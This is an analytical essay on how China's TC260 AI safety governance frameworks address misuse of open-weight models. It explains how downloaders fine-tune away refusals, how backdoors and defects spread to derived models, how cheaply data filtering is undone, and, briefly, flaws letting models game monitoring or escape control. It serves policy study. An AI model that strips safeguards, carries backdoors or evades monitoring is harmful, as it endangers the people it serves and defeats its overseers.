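# How China's AI safety governance frameworks treat misuse of open-source models

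## Background: open weights, removable safeguards and who writes China's AI rules

The AI Safety Governance Framework is a set of non-binding guidelines from TC260, the committee that drafts China's national cybersecurity standards. TC260 published the first version in September 2024 and new versions in September 2025 and September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) announced the latest. Each version classifies AI risks and sets out countermeasures. Since 2025, the listed risks have included those from models that anyone can download and alter.

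Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models, and the government encourages them to. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government could stop them, by legal or other means. He infers that officials did not regard the release of recent models such as DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. Explaining why the government promotes models it has identified as a source of danger involves both politics and engineering. This section starts with the engineering, because much depends on what happens to a model's safeguards once its developer releases the weights.

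### What a company gives up when it publishes weights

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, the developer runs trillions of words through the model and adjusts the weights little by little to improve its predictions. The weights store everything the model has learned, from French grammar to a tendency to refuse certain requests, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model.

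Many companies keep the file containing a model's weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Customers send questions and receive only the answers. The developer of an open-weight model instead puts the file online for anyone to download, run and alter. Chinese documents usually call such a model "open-source" (*kaiyuan*), even when the developer does not release the training data. The largest models can need millions of dollars in hardware to run at full capacity, according to Webster, but smaller ones run on an ordinary computer.

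Publishing a model's weights lets outside researchers study how the model works, and lets companies or hospitals adapt it to their own work without sending data to a supplier. But the developer loses control of the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators then found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. If the same fault had turned up in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month from a single website, OpenAI could not have done this, because existing copies keep working and nobody has to install an update.

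A developer can still remove the weights from the download page, which slows their spread, or publish a safer successor and hope that people switch to it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* recommends both. Neither does much to stop someone who wants the old version because it is less safe.

The company also can no longer check who its users are or watch for suspicious requests. Several owners in several countries may each change a model before it does any damage, and Casper and colleagues note that this makes it hard to decide who is accountable.

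### Safeguards, misuse and tampering

Developers can build safeguards into a model's weights or run them on their own servers. Model-level safeguards are in the weights, so everyone who downloads the model gets them. The most common is safety training, in which the developer shows the model harmful requests paired with refusals and adjusts the weights until it refuses reliably. Another is leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Provider-side safeguards, such as filters, monitoring and account bans, run on the company's servers and don't come with the download.

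Anyone with a copy of the weights can train the model further, which can undo its refusals. Some developers have tried to build refusals that resist this, but the UK AI Security Institute judges that existing methods fail within minutes. A team led by the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, found that it could modify all 21 open-weight models it tested to bypass their protections, according to the university's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*.

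Safeguard tampering means altering a model so that its safeguards weaken or disappear. Misuse means using a model to cause harm, for example in fraud, a cyberattack or weapons work, and it doesn't require tampering. A fraudster can ask an intact model for a polite letter from a bank, and nothing in the request gives the model a reason to refuse. A user can also word a forbidden request so that the refusal fails (a "jailbreak"), which works on closed models too.

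Some people weaken safeguards without intending misuse. Safety researchers remove a model's refusals to find out what it could do in the worst case, and the UK AI Security Institute calls such tests a crucial step before an open release. A company can also weaken a model's refusals by accident when it retrains the model on its own harmless records.

When a model is both tampered with and misused, different people may be responsible for each. Casper and colleagues point to thousands of open-weight text models that people have retrained specifically to disable their safeguards. A criminal who picks one of these needs no technical skill beyond running it. They also report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. A policy against tampering therefore has to address both the small number of people who alter models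 and the much larger number who download the results.

### Does the measure survive the download?

For any countermeasure, then, it is worth asking whether it still acts once someone has downloaded the weights.

A company can ban a customer who keeps asking its chatbot for malware, and if the model is closed, the customer loses access to it. A ban does not stop someone who runs an open-weight model on a private machine, because that person doesn't need an account. Identity checks and request monitoring fail for the same reason.

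An output filter is a separate program that reads the model's answers and blocks the harmful ones. Users cannot switch it off when the model runs on the company's servers. Developers can also publish a filter together with the weights, which Casper and colleagues consider very valuable, though they acknowledge that users can trivially disable it. The UK AI Security Institute considers such filters useful against accidents and unsophisticated offenders, and as a ready-made component for companies that build products on the model. But because a published filter only works if users leave it on, it offers rather little protection against deliberate misuse.

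Excluding weapons data from training is more promising. The developer removes texts on, for example, dangerous pathogens before training starts, so the model never acquires the knowledge and downloaders have no safeguard to switch off. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that China's 2025 framework recommends this for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. In experiments, the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and the research group EleutherAI found that filtering could be more than ten times as effective against malicious retraining as defences added afterwards. Casper and colleagues cite a filtering method that used less than 1% of the computing power of the training itself, although it also removed many harmless documents.

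Even this protection has limits, because someone who has the missing texts can train the model on them. Casper and colleagues hold that enough retraining on enough data will undo any safeguard. Filtering still forces an attacker to find the material and pay for the retraining. It seems to work well for whole fields of science but poorly for general tendencies such as toxic language or the refusal of harmful requests, and one attempt to apply it to gpt-oss had no useful effect. Hacking is especially difficult to filter because network defenders need much the same knowledge as attackers. A recommendation to exclude dangerous data is therefore stronger for biological weapons than for cyberattacks.

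### The CAC, TC260 and CNCERT-CC

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. It began in 2011 as an office for policing online content, and DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China’s Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) traces its origins to the Communist Party's propaganda system. Laws passed in 2016 and 2021 extended its powers to cybersecurity, data security and personal information. It is both a state regulator and the office of a party commission under Xi Jinping. In 2022 it fined the ride-hailing company DiDi US$1.2 billion without publishing the full decision. Chinese technology companies have good reason to heed the CAC's wishes, even when they appear in documents without legal force.

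TC260 dates from 2002. SESEC's *Report on TC260 Second Standards Week* (2025), from a European project that follows Chinese standards, places it formally under the Standardization Administration, with the CAC as coordinator. In practice, the CAC has closer ties to the committee than a coordinator would. TC260's chairman, Wang Jingtao, is a deputy director of the CAC, according to the agenda from SESEC (2026), and The Diplomat's *In a League of Its Own* (2023) describes the CAC's authority over the committee as direct.

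More than 800 organisations also take part in TC260's working groups, about 50 of them foreign companies. In spring 2026 the committee opened an AI group with 89 members, including Microsoft's Chinese subsidiary, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026). Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, chairs the group. Companies also helped with the 2025 framework, and Sheehan and Singer note that its acknowledgments name Alibaba. Alibaba publishes the Qwen models, which are among the most widely used open-weight models in the world, so at least one contributor to the guidance on open models had a direct interest in releasing them.

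The government moved CNCERT-CC, the national computer emergency response centre, from the industry ministry to the CAC in 2018, according to the US-China Business Council (2021). Jiang (2025) reported in *New AI safety governance framework unveiled* that CNCERT-CC developed the second framework with research institutes and companies. Xinhua lists the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a CAC technical centre among the drafters of the third framework and does not mention CNCERT-CC.

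### Which documents bind a company

China entered 2026 without a general AI law, as MoFo Tech's *AI Trends For 2026* notes. It governs AI through a mix of documents that differ greatly in legal force, though their titles can sound equally official in translation.

| Document | Who issues it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binding; only the constitution ranks higher |
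| Administrative regulation | State Council, China's cabinet | Binding; ranks below laws |
| Departmental regulation | A ministry or an agency such as the CAC | Binding, within limits set by the two above |
| National standard, GB/T | The state standardisation authority; TC260 drafts those on cybersecurity | Voluntary, until a company declares that it follows the standard |
| Framework | TC260 | None |

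The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) sets the upper part of this order. Its official translation uses "departmental rules" for the third row. Under Article 91, a department may not create new duties for companies or citizens unless a law or a State Council document gives it grounds. In principle, the CAC could not forbid the publication of weights without such grounds, though China's cybersecurity and data laws are broad enough that it might well find them there.

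In 2022, DigiChina raised the question of whether the CAC's regulations belonged in the third row, because that category was for State Council agencies and the CAC is formally part of the party. The legislature opened the category to other bodies in 2023, as NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023) describes. Article 91 now includes "bodies prescribed by law", which appears to cover the CAC. The CAC's regulations on AI services are the binding rules most relevant to open models.

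Chinese national standards marked GB are mandatory, and nobody may sell a product that fails one. Those marked GB/T are recommended, and under the National People's Congress' *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) the state only encourages companies to adopt them. But once a company publicly declares that it follows a GB/T standard, its products must comply, and it is liable in civil law if they do not. TC260 has also begun work on mandatory standards for AI agents and companion chatbots, but these concern finished applications and do not regulate the publication of weights itself.

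A framework imposes no obligations. Sheehan and Singer compare China's to the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, but expect China to turn its version into binding standards and regulations much faster. The record so far gives this prediction some support. Four months after the first framework, TC260 circulated a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it. Ten days after the second, it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. A countermeasure in a framework is therefore best read as a possible future requirement. If a framework has no countermeasure for altered open models, the standards that follow have less to build on.

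### Safety, security and *anquan*

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so translators of all these texts have to choose between the two. The official English title is *AI Safety Governance Framework*, but SESEC writes "AI Security Governance Framework". For TC260's new working group, SESEC uses "AI Security", while the newsletter *AI Safety in China* uses "AI Safety".

In English, "security" usually means protecting a system from attackers, and "safety" means protecting people from the system. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either or both, and often the only way to tell what it means in a given clause is to look at what the clause requires someone to do. The difference is large for open-weight models. If an intruder breaks into a company's servers and alters a model, the company is the victim and can restore a clean copy. But if a user alters a downloaded copy,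 nobody has broken into the company's systems, and the people at risk are those the user targets.

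## Framework 1.0 (September 2024): tampering as an attack on the model's owner

TC260's first framework, the *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024; "Framework 1.0"), addresses intruders who break into a company's systems and alter a model, but not users who lawfully download a model and remove its refusals. It came out on 9 September 2024 at the main forum of China Cybersecurity Week in Guangzhou, as Xinhua reported in *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024). The committee wrote it to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, the Chinese government's proposal for international cooperation on AI, and published an official English text alongside the Chinese one.

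The document sorts 26 risks into two groups of 13. "Inherent" risks come from models and algorithms, data, or the systems around them. "Application" risks come from how people use AI, and fall under the headings of cyberspace, the real world, cognition and ethics. The document then sets out technical measures (section 4), policies for government and industry (section 5) and guidelines for developers, service providers and users (section 6). A table at the end matches every risk to its technical measures, and is the best evidence of what the drafters thought each measure was for.

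### What counts as tampering

Clause 3.1.1(d), on "stealing and tampering", covers a model's "core algorithm information", including its parameters (the weights). TC260 lists four threats to this information: inversion attacks (reconstructing hidden details of a model from its behaviour), theft, modification, and the planting of backdoors, which are hidden faults that an attacker can trigger later. As a result, the owner loses intellectual property and business secrets, or the model becomes unreliable, makes wrong decisions and breaks down.

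Neither harm applies when a user removes the safeguards from a published model. Nobody can steal the weights, because the developer has already given them away. The altered model also isn't unreliable for its new operator, since it does what the operator wants. "Modification" could be read broadly enough to include this case, but the clause mentions no injury to anyone except the owner and those who depend on the model's output.

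It does fit one danger of open models quite well, though in that case the downloader is the victim. Someone might plant a backdoor in a popular model and upload the altered copy, which would then give faulty answers to the people who download it.

Clause 3.2.1(e) comes closer to addressing the misuse of open-source models. TC260 notes that companies commonly re-engineer or fine-tune foundation models, the large general models on which others build, and warns that a security flaw in the original will pass to the models built on it. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, is also how people remove refusals. But the clause is about flaws that start in the original model and spread to innocent builders, not flaws that a criminal introduces by retraining a sound model. One could argue that easily removed refusals are themselves a flaw that every copy inherits. TC260 adopted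 something like that view only in Framework 3.0, where it first listed removable safeguards among the inherent risks of models.

In clause 3.2.1(a), on harmful content, Framework 1.0 also mentions in passing that a model without "robust security mechanisms" may produce illegal or damaging information when a user asks for it. It does not discuss how a model might come to lack these mechanisms.

### What counts as abuse

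The list covers misuse itself more fully. Clause 3.2.1(d), on cyberattacks, includes finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, cracking passwords, writing malicious code and sending phishing emails, and TC260 adds that AI lowers the threshold for all of these. Clause 3.2.2(b) covers crime, including the use of AI to teach criminal techniques or make criminal tools. In clause 3.2.2(c), on "dual-use" technology (technology with both civilian and military uses), TC260 warns that AI could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to design, make, acquire or use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles.

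These clauses apply equally to open and closed models because they describe what a person does with AI and not how the person obtained it. That is adequate for describing harm, but it is a problem for countermeasures, most of which depend on who is running the model.

The omission is hard to attribute to ignorance. Three months earlier, the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, had published Kangeter's *A Lifecycle Approach to AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a report on malicious use and the implications of openness. A year after Framework 1.0, TC260 named open-source models as a source of risk in Framework 2.0, which Sheehan and Singer regard as the first authoritative discussion of the subject in China. They attribute the change to the rapid spread of open models from Chinese developers, so the question may have seemed less urgent in 2024.

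### A criminal with a downloaded model

Suppose a criminal downloads an open-weight model that is good at programming and retrains it on examples of harmful requests and compliant answers until it stops refusing. The criminal then has the model write ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and a phishing email that gets the ransomware into a hospital's network.

Framework 1.0 describes the harm in this story well. Malicious code and phishing appear in clause 3.2.1(d), and the ransomware is a criminal tool under 3.2.2(b). If the program searched for weaknesses automatically and attacked many targets, it would also count as a cyber weapon under 3.2.2(c). The retraining is the only step that no clause fits well.

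The table below lists the technical measures that Framework 1.0 matches to each relevant risk and shows whether they would still affect a criminal's copy of the model.

| Risk | Matching technical measure | Does it survive the download? |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing and tampering, 3.1.1(d) | Secure development standards, 4.1.1(b) | In part: flaws repaired before release stay repaired, but the user can still retrain the model |
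| Abuse for cyberattacks, 3.2.1(d) | Protection of the model against tampering during operation, 4.2.1(a) | No |
| Flaws passed on through reuse, 3.2.1(e) | The same protection, plus controls on the output of sensitive data, 4.2.1(a) and (b) | No, unless the new operator keeps them |
| Crime, 3.2.2(b) | Limits on services and removal of features open to abuse, 4.2.2(a); tracing of end use, 4.2.2(b) | No, except for features left out before release |
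| Misuse of dual-use technology, 3.2.2(c) | The same as for crime | No, with the same exception |

TC260 offers a single technical measure for cyberattacks, meant to keep outsiders from interfering with a running model. This makes sense if the attacker hijacks a model that a company operates. But a criminal who misuses an open-source model operates it himself, so he would be the one who had to install the protection.

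Clause 4.2.2(a) calls for limiting services according to the user's situation and removing features that people might abuse. A criminal who runs an open model himself is not using a service, so the limits do not affect him. A developer could in principle leave a dangerous ability out of the model before release, though offensive hacking skills are hard to separate from defensive ones.

End use cannot be traced under 4.2.2(b) because the criminal has no account with the developer. The drafters wrote this clause to address weapons of mass destruction, although their table applies it to crime in general.

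The more promising guidelines in section 6 rely on service providers and developers, who do not control the criminal's copy of the model. Service providers should monitor risks in real time and reserve the right to end a service when they detect misuse. Developers should make sure commercial versions can be restored to an earlier state, which would not affect that copy. They should also develop "effective and reliable alignment algorithms", methods for making a model's behaviour match intended values, such as the safety training that the criminal has undone.

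If the same person had rented access to a closed model, nearly all of these measures would have had some effect, and Framework 1.0's precautions are reasonable for that setting. However, Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and civil society groups, notes that customers can sometimes fine-tune even closed models to get around their safety measures. More broadly, AI Safety in China found that the framework listed serious risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but included few technical measures aimed at them.

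A few measures in Framework 1.0 could still help in the hospital case. Under section 6.1, the developer should run regular safety tests before release, and section 5.1 provides for registering AI systems above some threshold of computing and reasoning capacity. Testing the model with its refusals removed would show how much it helps a malware writer, and the developer could then decide not to publish it. But TC260 does not ask for such a test or mention withholding weights on safety grounds.

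After the attack, section 5.7 is more useful than any of the listed technical measures. It calls for tracking and sharing information about threats and incidents, and for emergency plans and drills. If the hospital reports the ransomware quickly, other hospitals can block it. This works wherever the model runs, because it acts on the attack and its targets. Arresting the attacker also works wherever the model runs, but the framework doesn't cover criminal law.

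Websites that host models for download might have been another place to intervene, especially if the criminal shares the altered model with others. Clause 4.1.3(b) calls for better detection of risks on platforms that bring many models together, with the stated aim of stopping attacks on the platform from affecting those models. It does not call for platforms to look for or remove models that someone has altered for harmful purposes.

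Section 6 does not really cover the criminal. He acts as a developer when he retrains the model and as a user when he runs it, but the guidelines for both assume good faith. TC260 gives general users six pieces of advice, such as choosing reputable providers, reading the terms of service and protecting their personal information. All six are meant to protect the user or the user's children, rather than to stop the user from harming others.

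### Leaving weapons data out of training

Clause 4.1.2(c) would also matter if the criminal wanted a biological weapon instead of ransomware. In it, TC260 calls for strict selection of training data to exclude sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. Sheehan and Singer noted this recommendation in the 2025 framework, but it was already in the 2024 version. Developers would apply it before training, so downloading the model does not undo it.

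Oddly, the framework's table lists this measure under two data risks, improper or poisoned training data and data leakage, rather than under weapons misuse. The drafters may have seen it mainly as a way to stop models from leaking sensitive information. The placement may also just be loose drafting, because the row on improper training data also includes the clause on cross-border data flows and export controls, which has little to do with poisoned data. Either way, Framework 1.0 seems to include its strongest safeguard for open models partly by accident.

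How well data filtering protects a model depends on what the attacker already has. In experiments by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, described in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the filtered models substantially resisted retraining on texts about biological threats for up to 10,000 training steps. But they could still use the missing information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool might. None of the defences they tested withstood an attacker who combined retraining with supplied documents.

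Measuring resistance in training steps can also make tampering seem more expensive than it is. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that someone with a suitable dataset could undo the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100 in computing time. Their own experiments were on protein models, which learn patterns in the building blocks of proteins much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses, especially the larger ones, but hardly changed performance on other proteins. Further training on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost ability, at a cost of $47 to $79 in computing time for the largest model, which has 3 billion parameters.

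Money is therefore a weak barrier, and most of the protection comes from how hard it is to find the missing data and know how to use it. This suggests that clause 4.1.2(c) protects most where the dangerous material is scarce or secret, as some details of nuclear weapons are, and much less where the material is in public databases, as many viral sequences are. The clause does not mention hacking, so it offers no protection against the ransomware.

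### Open source as a remedy for dependence

Framework 1.0 mentions open source once in sections 5 and 6, and not at all in its list of risks. In section 5.5, on supply chain security, TC260 proposes to "make AI technologies available to the public under open-source terms". The same passage calls for knowledge sharing, joint development of chips, frameworks and software, and a wider choice of suppliers.

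The corresponding risk, in clause 3.1.3(c), is that "certain countries" may use technology barriers and export restrictions to cut off supplies of chips, software and tools. Framework 1.0 names no country, but US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China are the obvious example. The framework thus treats open source as a remedy for dependence on foreign suppliers. The reference to knowledge sharing suggests that the drafters also saw open source as a benefit in its own right, though they did not develop the idea.

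Open source is a remedy for supply cutoffs because a foreign government can order a company to stop selling software but cannot easily take back code or weights that Chinese firms already hold. The same property causes the safety problem, since a developer cannot take back a model from a criminal either. Framework 1.0 includes the supply benefit but omits the misuse risk, so its support for open source does not conflict with anything in its list of risks.

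Framework 1.0 does address one kind of limit on handing over a model. Under clause 4.1.2(f), the "external provision" of models and algorithms should comply with export controls. The framework does not specify whether posting weights on a public website counts as external provision. That depends on China's binding rules.

The risk list also shaped later planning for standards. SESEC (2025) notes that TC260's draft standards plan of January 2025 links existing and future standards to the seven classes of risk in Framework 1.0. The list does not include the risk that someone lawfully downloads a model and uses it against someone else. By the time of the plan, the committee had already published 12 recommended national standards on AI security and was working on six more, along with a mandatory one.

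## Framework 2.0 (September 2025): open-source models named as a source of risk

TC260 published Framework 2.0 on 15 September 2025, during National Cybersecurity Week. The drafters revised the document after only twelve months because AI had advanced "beyond expectation", as they put it in the preface. According to *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), they had two breakthroughs in mind: strong reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before answering, and small, efficient open-source models, which made AI systems much easier to deploy.

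In Framework 2.0, TC260 cited the spread of cheap open models as a reason to reassess risk. Small models that perform well can run without expensive hardware, which helps fraud gangs as well as clinics and factories. A year earlier, TC260 had presented open source only as a remedy for dependence on foreign suppliers.

Framework 2.0 keeps the overall structure of the first version, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. It adds a third class of risk, "derivative" risks, meaning AI's wider effects on society and the environment, such as lost jobs and heavy electricity use. Sheehan and Singer count nearly thirty risks in all. TC260 describes two dangers specific to open models: their defects spread to whatever people build on them, and criminals can turn them into "malicious models". It also warns about weapons knowledge in AI models generally, which is harder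 to contain when anyone can download the model.

### How a defect spreads

Framework 1.0 already had a clause on flaws that pass from a foundation model to models derived from it. In Framework 2.0, TC260 applied this clause to open-source models and added that the flaws may worsen as they spread.

Suppose a developer publishes a base model with a hidden weakness that makes it ignore its instructions when a document contains a certain sequence of words. A bank fine-tunes the model to draft letters, a software company turns it into a programming assistant, and a hospital uses it to summarise patient records. Fine-tuning changes a model only slightly, so the weakness may well remain in all three products. An attacker can download the same base model and experiment on it in private for as long as he likes. Once he finds the words that work, he can try them on all three.

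A small flaw can therefore become a large one because so many products share it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of large models, describes how applications tend to fail together when a few open base models underlie a large share of them. Its examples of flaws that could spread this way include biases, weaknesses that attackers can exploit, and an ability to game post-deployment monitoring. A corrected version helps only the companies that choose to install it.

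The bank, the software company and the hospital act in good faith here and are among the victims. They want the developer to find the defect and have strong reason to install the fix.

### How a criminal gets a "malicious model"

TC260 also warned, in wording quoted by Sheehan and Singer, that open foundation models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". Without an open model, a gang that wanted its own AI would have to build one from scratch, which takes an enormous collection of text, skilled engineers and a great deal of computing power. An open foundation model gives the gang the product of that work for free.

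The gang then needs only a fairly short period of further training. It can train the model on examples that undo its refusals, or on material that makes it better at a particular crime, such as a collection of successful phishing emails. The gang can then use the model, sell it or post it online. Tse and colleagues point out that a single modification can give many users a model with weakened safeguards.

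In Framework 2.0, TC260 began to consider how people who obtain a model might use it to harm others, a step missing from Framework 1.0. A ransomware writer who retrains a downloaded model fits its 2025 warning well.

The warning still covers only part of misuse. It concerns training, so it doesn't obviously apply to a fraudster who uses an unmodified model to write a polite letter, or to someone who words a forbidden request so that the model doesn't refuse it. The quoted sentence also doesn't mention safeguards, whose removal TC260 did not explicitly name until Framework 3.0.

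How much easier an open model makes misuse depends on its size. Tse and colleagues argue that the largest models are still hard to misuse because running and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise. They expect the danger from such models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. A petty criminal can afford only a small model, which is usually less capable. But small models keep improving, which was one of the developments that led TC260 to revise the framework. The protection that cost provides is therefore likely to shrink.

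### Weapons knowledge in the training data

Framework 2.0 has a clause on loss of control over the "knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. Loss of control here means that dangerous knowledge spreads beyond the regimes states built to contain it, but elsewhere in the framework the phrase refers to AI systems that escape human direction.

In a passage that Jiang quotes, TC260 explains how people could get this knowledge from AI systems. Developers train models on broad collections of text, which may include the basic science of these weapons. Some systems also use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a set of documents and adds what it finds to the model's prompt. Without effective governance, extremists or terrorists could use such systems to learn about these weapons and even to design, make and use them.

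In 2024, TC260 warned only that AI could reduce the skill a non-expert needs. The new clause attributes the danger to how developers train models. Sheehan and Singer call it perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that modern AI training inevitably takes in dual-use knowledge.

The countermeasure is to exclude sensitive data on these weapons from training. Framework 1.0 had listed the same measure under data risks, but Sheehan and Singer present it as a response to the weapons risk, which makes more sense.

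Excluding the texts from training data addresses only half of the problem that TC260 describes, because a model can still use them if it retrieves them later, as the *Deep Ignorance* experiments showed. A company that runs a closed model can control which documents its search tool reaches and monitor what customers ask, but someone who runs an open model at home chooses the documents himself.

Hong Yanqing, a professor of cybersecurity at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considers the treatment of extreme risks one of the most important changes in Framework 2.0. In a Chinese commentary that Sheehan and Singer quote, he wrote that the framework had brought existential risks into policy considerations. His examples were the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and AI that develops uncontrollable behaviour. Jiang reports that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial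 Intelligence Laboratory, wrote a commentary on the CAC's website calling the new version a "major leap" because its core aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control.

Human control is an odd goal to apply to a malicious model, however, because the ransomware writer's model already does what he tells it. Society has lost any say over who controls the model. The measures that TC260 proposes against runaway AI, such as circuit breakers and a single emergency stop control, depend on an operator who would want to use them.

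### Risks and countermeasures compared

The framework centers on pairing each risk with technical countermeasures, according to Sheehan and Singer. The table below lists the pairs they describe that matter most for open models, along with what each countermeasure could do once the weights are public.

| Risk | Countermeasure | Effect after the download |
|---|---|---|
| Defects spread from open base models | Stronger assessment of how flaws propagate | Repairs made before release last; later repairs help only those who install them |
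| Criminals train "malicious models" | The same assessment | None on the criminal's copy, though a bad result could persuade a developer not to publish |
| Terrorists acquire weapons knowledge | Exclusion of sensitive data from training | Lasts until someone retrains the model on the missing texts or supplies them in the prompt |
| AI escapes human control | Circuit breakers and one-click control | Depends entirely on whoever runs the copy |

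To address open-source risks, TC260 proposes strengthening the "assessment of security flaws propagation from foundation models and open-source models". Sheehan and Singer find this "unsatisfying" without explaining why, but the reasons differ considerably between the two dangers.

Assessment is a sensible first step against defects that spread. A developer could test a base model for known weaknesses, fine-tune a few copies as customers would, and check which weaknesses remain. The bank in the earlier example could run its own tests before building anything. If someone fixed the flaws these tests found, fewer products would carry them. But the quoted recommendation does not specify who should do the assessment, whether it must come before release, or what should follow a bad result.

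The measure hardly seems to address the danger of malicious models, because a criminal adds the harmful behaviour to such a model after obtaining the original. A base model could pass a thorough search for inherited defects and still be very useful to a malware writer, because he needs a competent model.

The clause may also cover safety flaws, because "security" in the English text presumably translates *anquan*, which can also mean "safety". If easily removed refusals count as a safety flaw, an assessment should include an attempt to remove them. But the reader has to infer most of this argument, and TC260 does not explicitly ask for such a test.

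Despite their criticism, Sheehan and Singer consider it significant that the framework acknowledges open-source misuse at all, given that the Chinese government has generally supported open models. There is some support for their view. TC260 built its first standards plan around the risk list in Framework 1.0, so a danger on the list has a better chance of getting its own standard. The acknowledgments also name Huawei and Alibaba, which both have a stake in the matter, as contributors, but the warning about malicious models stayed in the published text.

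However, naming open-source models in a list of nearly thirty risks is a small commitment. Sheehan and Singer ask how the Communist Party ranks these risks. So far, China has written binding AI rules mainly to control politically sensitive content and secondarily to address privacy, discrimination and jobs, and they do not expect that to change. The acknowledgment is probably most useful as support for officials who want to do more, and its value depends on whether anyone uses it.

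The framework's broader policy recommendations include "establishing an AI safety assessment system", which could provide the testers that TC260's open-source countermeasure requires. Sheehan and Singer caution that the science of measuring AI risks was immature everywhere in 2025 and that China lagged behind the United States in evaluating frontier risks.

### Duties of publishers and adopters

Framework 1.0 had separate guidelines for developers, service providers and users. According to SESEC, TC260 rewrote that whole section in Framework 2.0 to follow the stages of an AI system's life. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, an analysis with a translation of the official announcement, lists these stages as research and development, deployment, operation and use, and counts more than 30 measures across them. It compares the first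 framework to a declaration and the second to an instruction manual.

This arrangement suits a company that builds a chatbot and then runs it, because the same firm can carry information from each stage to the next. With an open model, the developer may take part only in the first stage, while people it doesn't know handle the rest. Publishing the weights falls between development and deployment and is the developer's last chance to change course, but none of the four stages in Geopolitechs' list is devoted to it.

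Geopolitechs gives an example or two from each stage, which show responsibility shifting from the developer to the company that adopts the model. During development, there should be a way to return to an earlier version. Like a similar measure TC260 asked for in 2024, this lets a developer restore only the copies it holds. At deployment, someone should check third-party tools for vulnerabilities. This is the most useful example for open models because the company adopting the model would do the checking. If "tools" includes a downloaded model, that company would have a reason to look for inherited flaws before using it.

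For the operation stage, the examples are keeping logs and adding watermarks, which are hidden signals that identify AI-generated content. An honest operator of an open model can do both, and logs would help investigators after an accident. A criminal will not keep logs that could convict him, and he can avoid watermarks too. Tse and colleagues explain that a user can run an open model without them, or remove a labelling mechanism from the weights by further training or direct editing. For the last stage, use, the examples are advice to people not to enter sensitive data or rely on AI too much. Like the 2024 advice to users, this protects the person who receives it.

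The measures in these examples include several sensible steps for adopters of open models, but fewer requirements for publishers. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025), an article in the state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, describes the framework as assigning clear security responsibilities to developers, service providers and users. These roles are usually easy to distinguish with a closed model. But a hobbyist who downloads an open model, retrains it and posts the result is arguably all three, and the original developer may never know about the new version.

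Open source also appears among the policy measures for government and industry, where Geopolitechs groups it with supply chain security. Framework 1.0 also made this connection. A supply chain approach can help with defects, since it encourages companies to track which components they use and where they came from. It is less useful against someone who intends to use a working component to commit a crime.

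### Grading a model whose uses nobody knows

In 2024, TC260 introduced only the idea of grading AI systems. Framework 2.0 adds a way to grade the risks, so that the strictness of safety measures can match the level of risk. The grade is based on three factors: the application scenario (what people use the AI for), the AI's level of intelligence, and the scale of the application. SESEC gives the five levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious.

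A teacher, an electricity company and a criminal might all download the same open-weight model that is good at programming. The teacher uses it to write exercises for one class, the company connects it to the software that balances supply and demand on a regional grid, and the criminal retrains it to produce ransomware. The teacher's application would presumably rank as low risk, and the company's as major or worse, because an error could leave a whole region without power.

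The criminal's application is harder to classify. Its scenario is plainly dangerous, but its scale is tiny if scale means the number of users. A ransomware gang may have five members and thousands of victims. Counting users makes much more sense for ordinary products, where harm tends to grow with popularity, than for deliberate misuse. Counting the people affected would work better for misuse, but nobody could do that before the attack.

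The developer has an even harder task, because it must decide whether to publish the model before any of these applications exist. It can test the model's level of intelligence, but it cannot know the scenarios in which the model will be used. Download figures are a poor guide to scale, since one download may serve a single hobbyist or a company with a million customers. After release, according to Tse and colleagues, the developer cannot monitor deployments, detect patterns of abuse or trace a particular case of misuse to its source. Users can also raise the model's level of intelligence for a given task above what the developer tested, through further training or better tools.

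One solution is to grade each application but not the underlying model. The electricity company would then assess its own system, which seems fair because it knows the grid and the model's developer does not. But the criminal would not do an assessment, and the developer would have no grade to consult before releasing the model.

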